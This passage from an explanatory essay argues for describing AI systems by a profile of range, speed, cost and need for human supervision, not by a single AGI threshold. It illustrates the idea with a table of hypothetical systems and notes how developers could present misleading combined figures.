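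Ann and Ben could solve this by each forecasting both events. The need to score forecasts is therefore a good reason to share thresholds, but not to have only one. A court or a contract may still need a single yes-or-no answer, which the parties can get by choosing one of the thresholds in advance.

With many thresholds, though, a company can announce whichever one its system has just passed, while a critic can point to whichever remains. Publishing the full list before testing would make it harder to pick thresholds selectively.

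### Describing a system by a profile

People could describe a system's range, speed, cost and autonomy instead of asking whether it is AGI. The table does this for the five test systems, with speed and cost as multiples of a professional's. All five are assumed to be as autonomous as a professional. The table also includes a version of the fast and cheap system that is less autonomous.

| System | Range | Speed | Cost of the same work | Human help |
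|---|---|---|---|---|
| The costly | Full professional range | 1 | 100,000 | None beyond a professional's needs |
| The slow | Full professional range | 1/100 | 1 | None beyond a professional's needs |
| The matched | Full professional range | 1 | 1 | None beyond a professional's needs |
| The fast and cheap | Full professional range | 30 | 1/30 | None beyond a professional's needs |
| The narrow research system | AI research only | 30 | 1/30 | None beyond a researcher's needs |
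| The fast and cheap, with supervision | Full professional range | About 6 | About 1/6 | One hour for each eight-hour task |

The last row shows why autonomy needs its own column. The AI still finishes its part of an eight-hour task in 16 minutes for about $13, but an hour of human help brings the total to 76 minutes and $63, which removes most of its advantage in speed and cost. Halperin's three hours with his playlists illustrate the same problem.

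A profile would also make the argument about Astra easier to investigate. Brockman and Marcus could disagree about the word "AGI" but agree to measure what share of office tasks Astra completes, how long it takes and how often a person must step in. They would also need to know how long people take, because OSWorld's 40 minutes per task is slow if a person needs 10 minutes but fast if a person needs three hours.

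The figures in a profile have to come from the same test runs. Otherwise a developer could combine the range of an expensive version that reasons for hours with the price of a cheap version that fails half the tasks, and describe a system that doesn't exist. A single average for each column can also mislead. An AI that is 100 times faster than people at writing code but slower at checking a video may be fast on average and still delay a project that needs both.

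Forecasters have to turn a profile back into thresholds. Three levels for each of the four properties would give 81 combinations, far more than most experts would answer questions about. A survey could ask about a few that matter for particular decisions, such as AI that can do all remote work at human cost with no supervision, or AI that can do only AI research but does it 30 times faster than people.
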